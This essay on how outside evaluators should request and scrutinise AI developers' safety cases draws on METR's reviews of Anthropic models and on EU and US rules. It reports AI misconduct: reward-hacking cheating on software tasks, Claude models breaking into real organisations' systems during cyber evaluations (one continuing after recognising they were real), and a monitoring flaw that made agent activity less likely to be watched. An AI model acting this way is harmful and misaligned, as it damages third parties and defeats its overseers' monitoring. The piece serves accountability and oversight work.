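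METR was less confident in its Opus 4.6 review. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, though METR cautions that the comparison was not rigorous. An assessment that missed this kind of behaviour might have missed something worse. METR also expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial.

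METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

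Anthropic's main evidence for the upper limit was a survey of 16 employees, which it also relied on in the automated R&D section. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. METR also objected to the wording, because Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs on whether the model had reached a higher danger level and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

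Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. While reviewing the R&D section, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered this a significant flaw in how Anthropic presented its evidence.

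The last weakness was in the logic. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. But research might still accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction. METR was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

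METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated R&D if it had seen only the evidence in the original February report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR's confidence about sabotage in the March review was also based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

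An evaluator in this position should judge separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer's argument establishes it. A customer who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous needs the first judgment. Someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's methods for the next model needs the second, because there won't be months of uneventful public use to draw on when Anthropic decides whether to release that model.

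METR's tables usefully have separate columns for agreement, analytical rigour and adequacy of information, but its grading scale partly merges them again. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is bad enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Once outside evidence had persuaded METR that the conclusion was right, even a serious flaw in Anthropic's reasoning could not count as critical. METR acknowledges that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply it. A reader who skims the table and sees no critical issues could easily think that the argument had passed. It would be clearer to grade the argument as though the developer's evidence were all there was, and to explain separately what else the evaluator knows.

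Readers also need to know that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. If a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones may not be typical. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way, so people could at least have noticed if one was never published.

### Choosing which claims to test

Before reading the developer's conclusion, an evaluator should write down its own estimate of the risk and what it would expect to find if the risk were higher. This helps it avoid adopting the developer's opinion, much as Barrett's team guarded against adopting one another's. METR worried that the wording of Anthropic's survey might lead employees to understate the model's abilities. Reading on the first page of a document that the risk is "very low" could similarly lead a reviewer to underestimate it.

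It also helps to keep the first review of the developer's document on record. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Together, Anthropic's revisions and answers removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, which covers the original report. Someone who read only the later review would overestimate the work Anthropic had done before outsiders asked questions.

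The evaluator next ranks the claims by whether the conclusion would still hold if each were false, and by how good the current evidence for each is. The claims to test first are those that the conclusion depends on and that have weak evidence. Anthropic's staff survey is an obvious candidate, since the R&D conclusion rested mainly on 16 answers. By contrast, it would have been a waste of time to test Anthropic's claim in the pilot report that Opus 4's vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training, was a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this barely counted as evidence, but the conclusion did not depend on it.

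Developers can make the ranking easier. METR complained in the pilot review that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the company's argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, with a list of limitations. The evaluator still has to look for claims that the developer left out. Part of the conclusion in Anthropic's pilot report depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. Anthropic dropped this condition from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR objected. Comparing a new report with the previous one is an easy way to find such omissions.

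The evaluator should then test a sample of claims directly by examining the material behind the developer's summary, such as the questionnaire, the transcripts or the calculation. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of AI agents and defeated it with modest effort, although METR thinks doing so would be very hard for current models.

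Most of the sample should come from the top of the ranking, but a few claims chosen at random are worth adding because the ranking may be wrong. If one in five of a developer's factual statements contains a mistake, an evaluator who checks five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one mistaken statement, and one who checks ten has an 89% chance. If only one in twenty is mistaken, five random checks will find a mistake just 23% of the time. A small sample can therefore expose a careless report, but a sample without mistakes doesn't show that the whole report is free of them.

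Some claims are hard to test directly because they concern something that has not happened. METR relied partly on the absence of major incidents. The likelihood ratio works for this kind of evidence as it does for a test result, provided that the evaluator asks what people would have seen if the claim were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a dangerous model would have caused a publicly known incident by now. The chance of no known incidents is then 10% if the model is dangerous and close to 100% if it is safe, so the lack of known incidents multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about ten. A reader who started at 50% would end up at 91%. But if hardly anyone is looking, the chance of an incident becoming known might be only 20%. The lack of known incidents then multiplies the odds by 1.25, and the same reader ends up at 56%.

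The evaluator needs to know who was looking for incidents, and how thoroughly. In October 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that statements about finding none would be more convincing. In March it recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

### How long the conclusion lasts

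An evaluator who still agrees with the developer's case should state which models the agreement covers and when it lapses. METR's conclusion on automated R&D applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not to the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic listed conditions under which its conclusion on sabotage would extend to other near-future models, and METR mostly agreed with those conditions.

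Such conclusions can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese site ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These models came only a few months after Opus 4.6.

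A conclusion that the case is sound should lapse when the developer trains a more capable model, weakens a safeguard, gives the model a new kind of access or discovers an incident that the evaluator did not know about. It should also have an expiry date, because outsiders may never hear about these events.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

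All three incidents happened during exercises in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the environment, which the evaluation company Irregular had built, was connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed. The three models behaved differently:

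- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then it convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
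- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of these was Opus 4.6. But in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of that model, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found the transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. It then broke into a third party's machine and gained administrator access. This happened in January 2026, before Anthropic shared its Opus 4.6 sabotage report with METR and METR agreed with it.

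The reviews may have missed something important. METR's confidence in March rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents, but an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system undetected. The earliest of the other incidents happened in April and was not discovered until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," the former US defence official Gregory Allen told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

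On this reading, the models' behaviour also counts against the reviews. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, arguing that Claude should have realised it was operating in the real world and alerted Anthropic. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic partly agreed. It blamed poor operational security and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it had described both problems in earlier system cards.

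The other reading is that the events fell outside the scope of the reviews. METR had assessed the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe, and these break-ins, though serious for the victims, were far from catastrophic. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were also running without the safeguards used in released versions, and METR's remark about the lack of incidents referred to public use. A reviewer of a sabotage report would not normally inspect the network settings of a contractor's test environment. METR had even warned that Opus 4.6 might be misaligned in ways that the alignment assessment had not caught.

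The second reading seems right about METR's conclusions, and the first seems right about some of its evidence. The four incidents don't show that Opus 4.6 was likely to contribute to a catastrophe. But they do show that Anthropic could overlook a break-in for months even with the full transcript, so the lack of known incidents deserved less weight than it seemed to in March. The evidence about public use is probably weaker too, since fewer people can see what a model does there.

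Anthropic has since repaired some of this damage with a more thorough search. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The absence of such cases is much better evidence after a search like that, although Claude may fail to recognise bad behaviour in another copy of Claude. METR had already recommended in March that Anthropic use models from several companies or of several types, along with human checks, for important reviews of this kind.

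By September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. In July it had said it planned to let METR see every transcript and run the relevant models. In October it gave METR staff employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

### Does a careful developer deserve less testing?

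Few evaluators can do this work, and METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot review and seven on the automated R&D section. Spending less time on Anthropic would leave more for developers that publish less and may well be more dangerous. Each review also produces a public list of Anthropic's mistakes, which companies that publish nothing avoid. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praised the pilot report as a precedent because no developer had previously produced something like a safety case for a model. Other developers may be slower to follow if they expect mainly criticism.

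Scarcity is a good reason to test fewer claims, and sometimes to do a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, while METR used extensive non-public data to review the R&D section of the same report. Evaluators can reserve their deepest access for new or changed claims. They should probably also spend some of the time they save on less open developers, even though they will learn less per week there.

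Limited documentation is a poor reason to stop checking, because simple requests led to some of the most useful discoveries about Anthropic. When METR asked for details about training pressure, Anthropic found that its answer had been wrong. When METR asked about the survey, a missing answer turned up. Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in because it had to gather transcripts for someone else to read.

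Evaluators can do more to avoid punishing openness. They should never compare developers by the number of published criticisms, since a developer that discloses more gives them more to criticise. They should also report what the developer fixed, as METR does in its pilot review, which records that an earlier draft had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and that the final version had three significant issues and nine minor ones. If a developer publishes too little for anyone to find a mistake, the evaluator should say clearly that the lack of criticism is not a sign of quality.

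A developer could also qualify for lighter testing. One reasonable condition would be that direct checks find no errors in the claims its case depends on for several reviews in a row. Anthropic does not yet meet this condition, because in each of METR's first three reviews, METR's exchanges with the company revealed at least one answer, experiment or survey result that was wrong or unreliable.

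## How to request a safety case and what developers must already produce

METR could question Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic had already written a report and agreed to discuss it. Most evaluators have to start by asking for a document, so it helps to know which ones the developer should already have. A developer can more easily justify refusing to write a new document for a stranger than withholding one it has just sent to a regulator, especially if the evaluator offers to keep it confidential.

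### What the law requires

Four sets of rules matter most to an evaluator of frontier models. The first two in the table already apply.

| Rule | What the developer must produce | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | A safety framework, and a "Model Report" on the models it puts on the EU market | The EU's AI Office, without redactions; the public gets summaries where necessary | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
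| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public gets the first two, possibly redacted; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public, possibly with redactions | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | A safety framework, and an independent audit of compliance every year | The public gets the framework | Audits from 2028 |

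The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but enforcement began only a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

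The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An evaluator can ask Meta what those means are, but shouldn't assume that Meta has written a Model Report.

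The full text of the chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the Model Report, a signatory must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must normally update the report at least every six months, with a log of the changes, if the model is among its most capable on the market.

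Outside evaluators have no right to read any of this. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while everyone else may get a summary. The Code does give some evaluators access to models. Its Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

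The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model used only internally may not have one. This is a serious gap, because the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during the developers' own tests. California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

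SB 53 also helps an evaluator who has only a redacted document. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. So the evaluator knows the full text exists and can ask for the explanation if it is missing.

New York's law will add similar duties. Illinois goes further, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Large developers there must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, so a clean audit would not establish that a model is safe.

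### What developers have promised

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The February and August 2026 reports are already public, so an evaluator can ask directly for the internal review or the unredacted passages, both of which METR has seen in the past. OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for frontier training in September 2026, which an evaluator can cite when asking whether a safety case exists for a particular training run.

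Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may be most useful for approaching Meta, which has promised less elsewhere.

Many promises are too vague to break. Charnock and colleagues quote the wording on external evaluation from three safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Asking whether the company considered outside evaluation appropriate for this particular model, and why, is more useful than accusing it of breaking such a promise. The answer may be unsatisfying, but it will be about a decision the company made.

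### What to put in the request

An evaluator who asks for "your safety documentation" will probably receive a link to the system card. Barrett and colleagues wrote a more precise list of what developers should supply, after a review in which they had to reconstruct much of that material themselves. The table presents the main items as questions and compares them with what an EU signatory should already have written.

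| Question for the developer | What the Model Report should already contain |
|---|---|
| What decision does the safety case support? | How the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders had any influence |
| What exactly do you claim, and what is the argument? | A detailed justification for accepting the risks |
| Which system does this cover, and who will use it for what? | The model versions, their past uses and their expected uses |
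| How could this system cause severe harm? | The risks identified, and the results of modelling them |
| How did you test it? | The results, scoring and elicitation methods, with random samples |
| Which safeguards does the argument depend on? | All safety measures and their limitations |
| Where is the argument weakest? | Uncertainties about how people will use the model, but no ranking of weak points |
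| How confident are you in the main claim? | An estimate of each risk, but not of confidence in the argument |
| What result or change would overturn the conclusion? | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

A signatory's claim that it would need months to answer all these questions is therefore hard to believe. It may not yet have written answers to the two about the weakest point and its own confidence, but an informed employee could answer those in an afternoon.

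The request should name the decision and the system as narrowly as possible, because a broad question such as "Is the model safe?" invites a general answer. Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer will soon let a new model work as a coding agent on the company's own servers. The evaluator should ask for the argument that this agent cannot cause severe harm on those servers. The evaluator can then ask which code and passwords the agent can reach, who reviews its changes, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm at night.

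Barrett and colleagues want evidence that the controls were running in the setting the safety case covers, along with examples of failures and near misses. Descriptions of safeguards are not enough because they can be wrong. Anthropic would presumably have told anyone who asked that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access, but a log of outgoing connections could have revealed that they did have access.

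For tests, the request should cover how the developer chose its pass mark, what, if anything, it did to detect or prevent deliberate underperformance, and why it expects the results to hold outside the test.

Other items on the list are harder to provide. Barrett and colleagues want the documents that accompany a safety case in established industries: a log of hazards, numerical limits on the probability of harm, a plan linking each safety requirement to a test, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Many AI developers probably lack some of these, and a developer under pressure to provide a number may invent one. It would be more useful to ask which of these documents exist and to accept "we have no estimate" as an answer.

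Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to list their unresolved doubts, though they note that a completed safety case should have none. Developers may therefore list fewer doubts if they expect reviewers to call their case incomplete for admitting one. Evaluators who want an honest list should say in the request that they will not hold the number of doubts against the developer.

They also recommend that a safety case used for deployment name the organisation as its author, not individual employees. The organisation takes responsibility for releasing the model, and criticism is easier to give and receive when it is not aimed at individuals. For the same reason, requesters should write to whoever is responsible for risk at the company and ask who approved the decision. One way to satisfy the EU Code is to have an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor risk without also running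 research or products. If the company has such an executive, they are the obvious person to write to.

### How to ask

Evaluators should request a safety case early and in writing, because if they wait for the release announcement they will have no chance of influencing the release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barrett's team needed three months for a single safety case.

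An evaluator who asks early can first write to ask the developer to state its claim, describe the system and identify the routes to harm, and can request test transcripts later. Barrett and colleagues would have preferred this order.

EU signatories may say that their Model Report isn't finished. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must immediately provide an interim version that includes its reasons for going ahead. The central argument should therefore exist in writing by the day of release, and the evaluator can ask for the interim version.

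The letter should set a date for the reply, preferably before the developer makes its decision, and explain what the evaluator will record if no reply comes. It should also explain in detail how the evaluator will keep the document confidential. Charnock and colleagues describe protections that other industries use, including encrypted file transfer, accounts that expire automatically and rooms where visitors read documents on site. They also note that evaluators who work for several AI companies might inadvertently pass knowledge between them. The evaluator can address this by naming the people who will read the document and disclosing whom else they work for.

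Some legal worries are harder to remove. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. A confidentiality agreement cannot override a court order. The evaluator can promise to warn the developer of any legal demand where the law allows. It can also read the documents without keeping copies, so it has less to hand over.

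Any confidentiality agreement should still let the evaluator disclose that it requested a safety case and how the developer answered. Otherwise, there would be no public record of a refusal.

### Does the document exist?

Whether a safety case exists and whether the evaluator may read it should be separate questions in the letter. A developer that receives them as one question can reply that its safety documentation is confidential, which answers neither. The letter could ask:

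- Is there a written safety case for this model and this decision?
- If so, what are its date and version, and who approved it?
- May we read it, and on what terms?
- If there isn't one, how did you decide that the risk was acceptable?

A developer may have good reasons to withhold the contents of a safety case, but these reasons rarely justify hiding that the case exists. An attacker learns almost nothing from its date and version number. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that developers who withhold evidence should state that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

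A company asked for its "safety case" could truthfully say that it has none, even if it holds a Model Report with the same reasoning. The evaluator should therefore name in the request every document that the developer is supposed to have under the rules and promises above, and add "or any other document that serves this purpose".

### Accepting something less

If the developer won't hand over the full document, the evaluator can accept a substitute. The first letter should list the substitutes in order of preference, since a developer left to choose will tend to offer whatever costs it least. A sensible order is:

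1. The complete document, which the evaluator reads at the developer's office without taking a copy.
2. A redacted copy, in which the developer marks each gap and explains what the missing material contributes to the argument.
3. The argument without the evidence, including its assumptions, limitations and thresholds.
4. The evidence without the argument, such as system descriptions, sample logs, outputs from monitors and examples of failures.
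5. A summary that the developer writes for outsiders.
6. A signed statement that answers specific questions.

Further down the list, the evaluator depends more on what the developer chooses to say. An evaluator could reasonably swap the third and fourth items, depending on its access to the model. An evaluator that can test the model can produce some of its own evidence, and mostly lacks the developer's reasoning. One without access may learn more from the logs.

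An evaluator can accept a summary without withdrawing its request for the full document. The record should show both what the evaluator asked for and what it received.

For each request, the evaluator should record the date, the recipient, the exact wording and any reply. "The company did not cooperate" is too vague to be useful. A better entry would be, "On 2 November we asked whether a safety case exists for internal use of the model. On 16 November the company confirmed that it does, and declined to share it because it describes the company's monitoring system." The evaluator should show the entry to the developer before publishing it, because a request may have gone to the wrong person or a reply may not have arrived.

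### Refusals should come with reasons

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators in embedded assessments should get any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer should tell them the reason. The two sides can write this rule into their agreement beforehand. An evaluator with no agreement cannot insist on it, but can still ask why the developer refused and publish the answer.

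A specific reason for withholding material identifies the material and the harm that sharing it would cause. "It is confidential" is too general, because nearly everything in a safety case is confidential. A developer might instead say that the settings of its monitoring system would show an attacker which behaviour goes unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may need to restrict such details, along with internal infrastructure layouts, security configurations and proprietary tests.

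A specific reason for refusing also limits what the developer can withhold. For example, protecting a monitor's settings does not justify withholding the claim that the monitor supports, or how often it missed bad behaviour in tests. The evaluator can then check whether one of the protections it offered would address the developer's concern. If the developer fears a leak, letting the evaluator read the documents on site may be enough. If the developer lacks the staff to redact 200 pages, the evaluator can ask for the ten that matter most.

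Developers will sometimes make excuses for refusing to share a safety case, and an outsider often can't tell these from real reasons. But a specific excuse is easier to expose later, for example when the company shows the same material to a customer or another evaluator. Whatever the reason, a refusal alone is weak evidence about whether the model is safe.

### The burden on small developers

One objection to these requests is that only large companies have the staff to meet them. Gathering documents takes engineers' and lawyers' time, and a small company may have no lawyers of its own. If writing a safety case took as long as Barrett's team spent reviewing one, about four person-months, it would use less than 2% of a 20-person company's annual working time but 11% of a three-person company's. Several evaluators might also send the same company different questionnaires.

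The EU Code makes some allowance for this by letting small and medium-sized companies put less detail into their Model Reports, to the extent their size and capacity require, and ask the AI Office for help with some duties. The problem may still grow. The chairs who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 developers would fall under the chapter, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the AI Act's current computing threshold within a few years.

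The usual proposal is to make demands depend on how much harm the system could do. Barrett and colleagues set the required rigour this way, and Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access similarly proposes three levels of access and information. For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators might only query the model and receive minimal information. A significant jump in capability would call for partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. The highest level, with full access and comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

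This reply seems right to me but incomplete, because a small company can still create a severe risk. Under the EU Code, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and small companies should have simplified ways to comply. These principles can conflict. A company with 20 employees could release a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall, and the harm to people would be no less serious because the company was small.

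The evaluator also may not know how severe the harm could be until it has read the documents, so it has to start with what is visible from outside, such as the model's scores on public tests, the number of users, the tools it can operate and whether anyone can download it. If none of these is worrying, a page of answers to the nine questions may be enough. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask for more.

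The questions a developer has to answer should depend on how much harm its model could do, but a small company should have easier ways to answer them. It might get a later deadline, reply in a phone call that the evaluator writes up, or send one set of answers to everyone who asks. If its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it still has to explain why it believes the model won't.

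## Working with redactions, written statements and restricted access

Developers respond to most requests for a safety case with partial disclosure. They may black out passages, sign a statement, let some employees answer questions, or give the evaluator supervised access. An evaluator can learn something from each of these, but may also become more confident than it should be.

### Redacted text

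An evaluator who receives a redacted document should work out how much of the argument depends on each gap. The simplest way is to assume that the missing passage contains nothing useful and ask whether the conclusion still follows. For example, suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of bad behaviour by its coding agents. If the developer has redacted only the monitor's settings, the evaluator can still judge the claim by the test results, but if the test results are redacted, the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

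A developer that won't show an evaluator an important redacted passage may agree to show it to another evaluator whom both sides trust.

Readers can see where a document has been redacted, but a document with no redactions can leave out more. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report had no specific redactions to comment on, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

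Developers also redact what evaluators write. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Some such rule is reasonable, since the evaluator may have seen trade secrets or security weaknesses. But the information that helps readers judge a model's risk is often what the company considers a trade secret.

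Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. Readers need that statement because redaction can remove most of the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Readers then see an unsupported opinion or, worse, assume that the hidden evidence is strong.

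### Attestations and the GPT-5 checklist

An attestation is a developer's formal written statement that something the evaluator cannot check is true. It is most useful for facts that outside tests can't reveal, such as how the developer trained a model or whether it has a more capable, unreleased one.

METR relied on attestations when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. To assess whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow it, might cause a catastrophic loss of control, METR measured what the model could do and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review found many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI then answered what METR called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident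 that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

METR produced the results itself, but OpenAI's statements were part of the reason to believe that the results meant what they appeared to mean. Reviewers cannot tell from a model's reasoning alone whether training taught the model to sound innocent. They would have to see the training records or ask the developer, which is why METR later asked Anthropic about training pressure. For the same reason, METR's overall judgement of the risk depended partly on OpenAI's answers.

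Readers of METR's report could not examine those answers closely. METR's Lucas Sato wrote in an online comment that the published version omitted details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

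That is a fair defence of the review, but readers most need the wording of an attestation. "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" could be true even if the company had accidentally taught it to do so, whereas "No reward in any training run depended on the content of the reasoning" rules out much more. A reader told only that the company gave satisfactory answers cannot tell which kind of statement it made.

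Attestations can also be wrong although nobody is lying, as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was. The person who signs may never have worked on the training run, or may have checked the final model but not the version that the company uses internally. An evaluator should therefore ask for:

- the exact claim, with the model version and the period it covers
- the name or role of the person who checked it, and how they checked
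- any exceptions the developer knows about
- a promise to correct the statement if the developer later finds it false

It is also worth asking for any document the signer consulted. In its pilot review of Anthropic, METR (2025) distinguished existing internal materials from written answers to its questions and from interviews. An internal document that predates the evaluator's question is usually better evidence than a statement written in reply, because its author was not writing to satisfy an evaluator.

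### The Frontier Risk Report

METR used written answers on a larger scale in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four companies. It first wrote private reports, then got the companies' approval for non-public details before publishing.

Writing a private report first lets an evaluator be frank about security weaknesses and gives the company a chance to correct mistakes before the public sees them. It also means somebody at the company has read the full criticism, even if little of it is published. But a company deciding which details to approve for publication will more readily approve the flattering ones. In a report covering four companies, the one that approves the most details may also look the worst. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking every company for the same items and publishing a list of which ones each approved.

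Answers like these go out of date with each new model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the report's questionnaire and gave METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers and security staff can check a text for secrets, but a communications team's usual job is to protect the company's reputation, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to require its approval.

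### Interviews

An evaluator can use interviews to establish how a safeguard works in practice, which may differ from the safety case's description. For example, the evaluator can ask who reads the monitor's alerts and how many they ignored last week. Employees can also mention things the evaluator did not know to ask about. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell onsite evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

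This works badly if the developer chooses who attends. Even a developer with no wish to deceive will tend to send articulate, senior people who are proud of the system, and they may sincerely describe how it is supposed to work rather than how it does.

Letting the evaluator choose its interviewees has limited value, because the evaluator rarely knows whom to ask. If five of a company's 200 technical staff know about a serious problem, an evaluator who interviews ten of the 200 at random has only a 23% chance of meeting any of the five. The evaluator would be more likely to learn of the problem if those five could approach it in private, so employees' right to do so matters at least as much as the evaluator's right to choose whom it interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR proposed in October 2026 that developers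 allow private interviews with staff.

Statements made from memory can also be inaccurate. If an engineer recalls that a test ran "about a hundred times", the evaluator should record this as a recollection and look for the log.

### Supervised access

An evaluator working inside the company can test the real system rather than a copy that the developer has prepared. During a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, METR's researcher found that changing a single setting on a machine made Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of internal agents, which made monitoring of that activity much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator might never have encountered it, because a reconstructed system might not have included the flaw.

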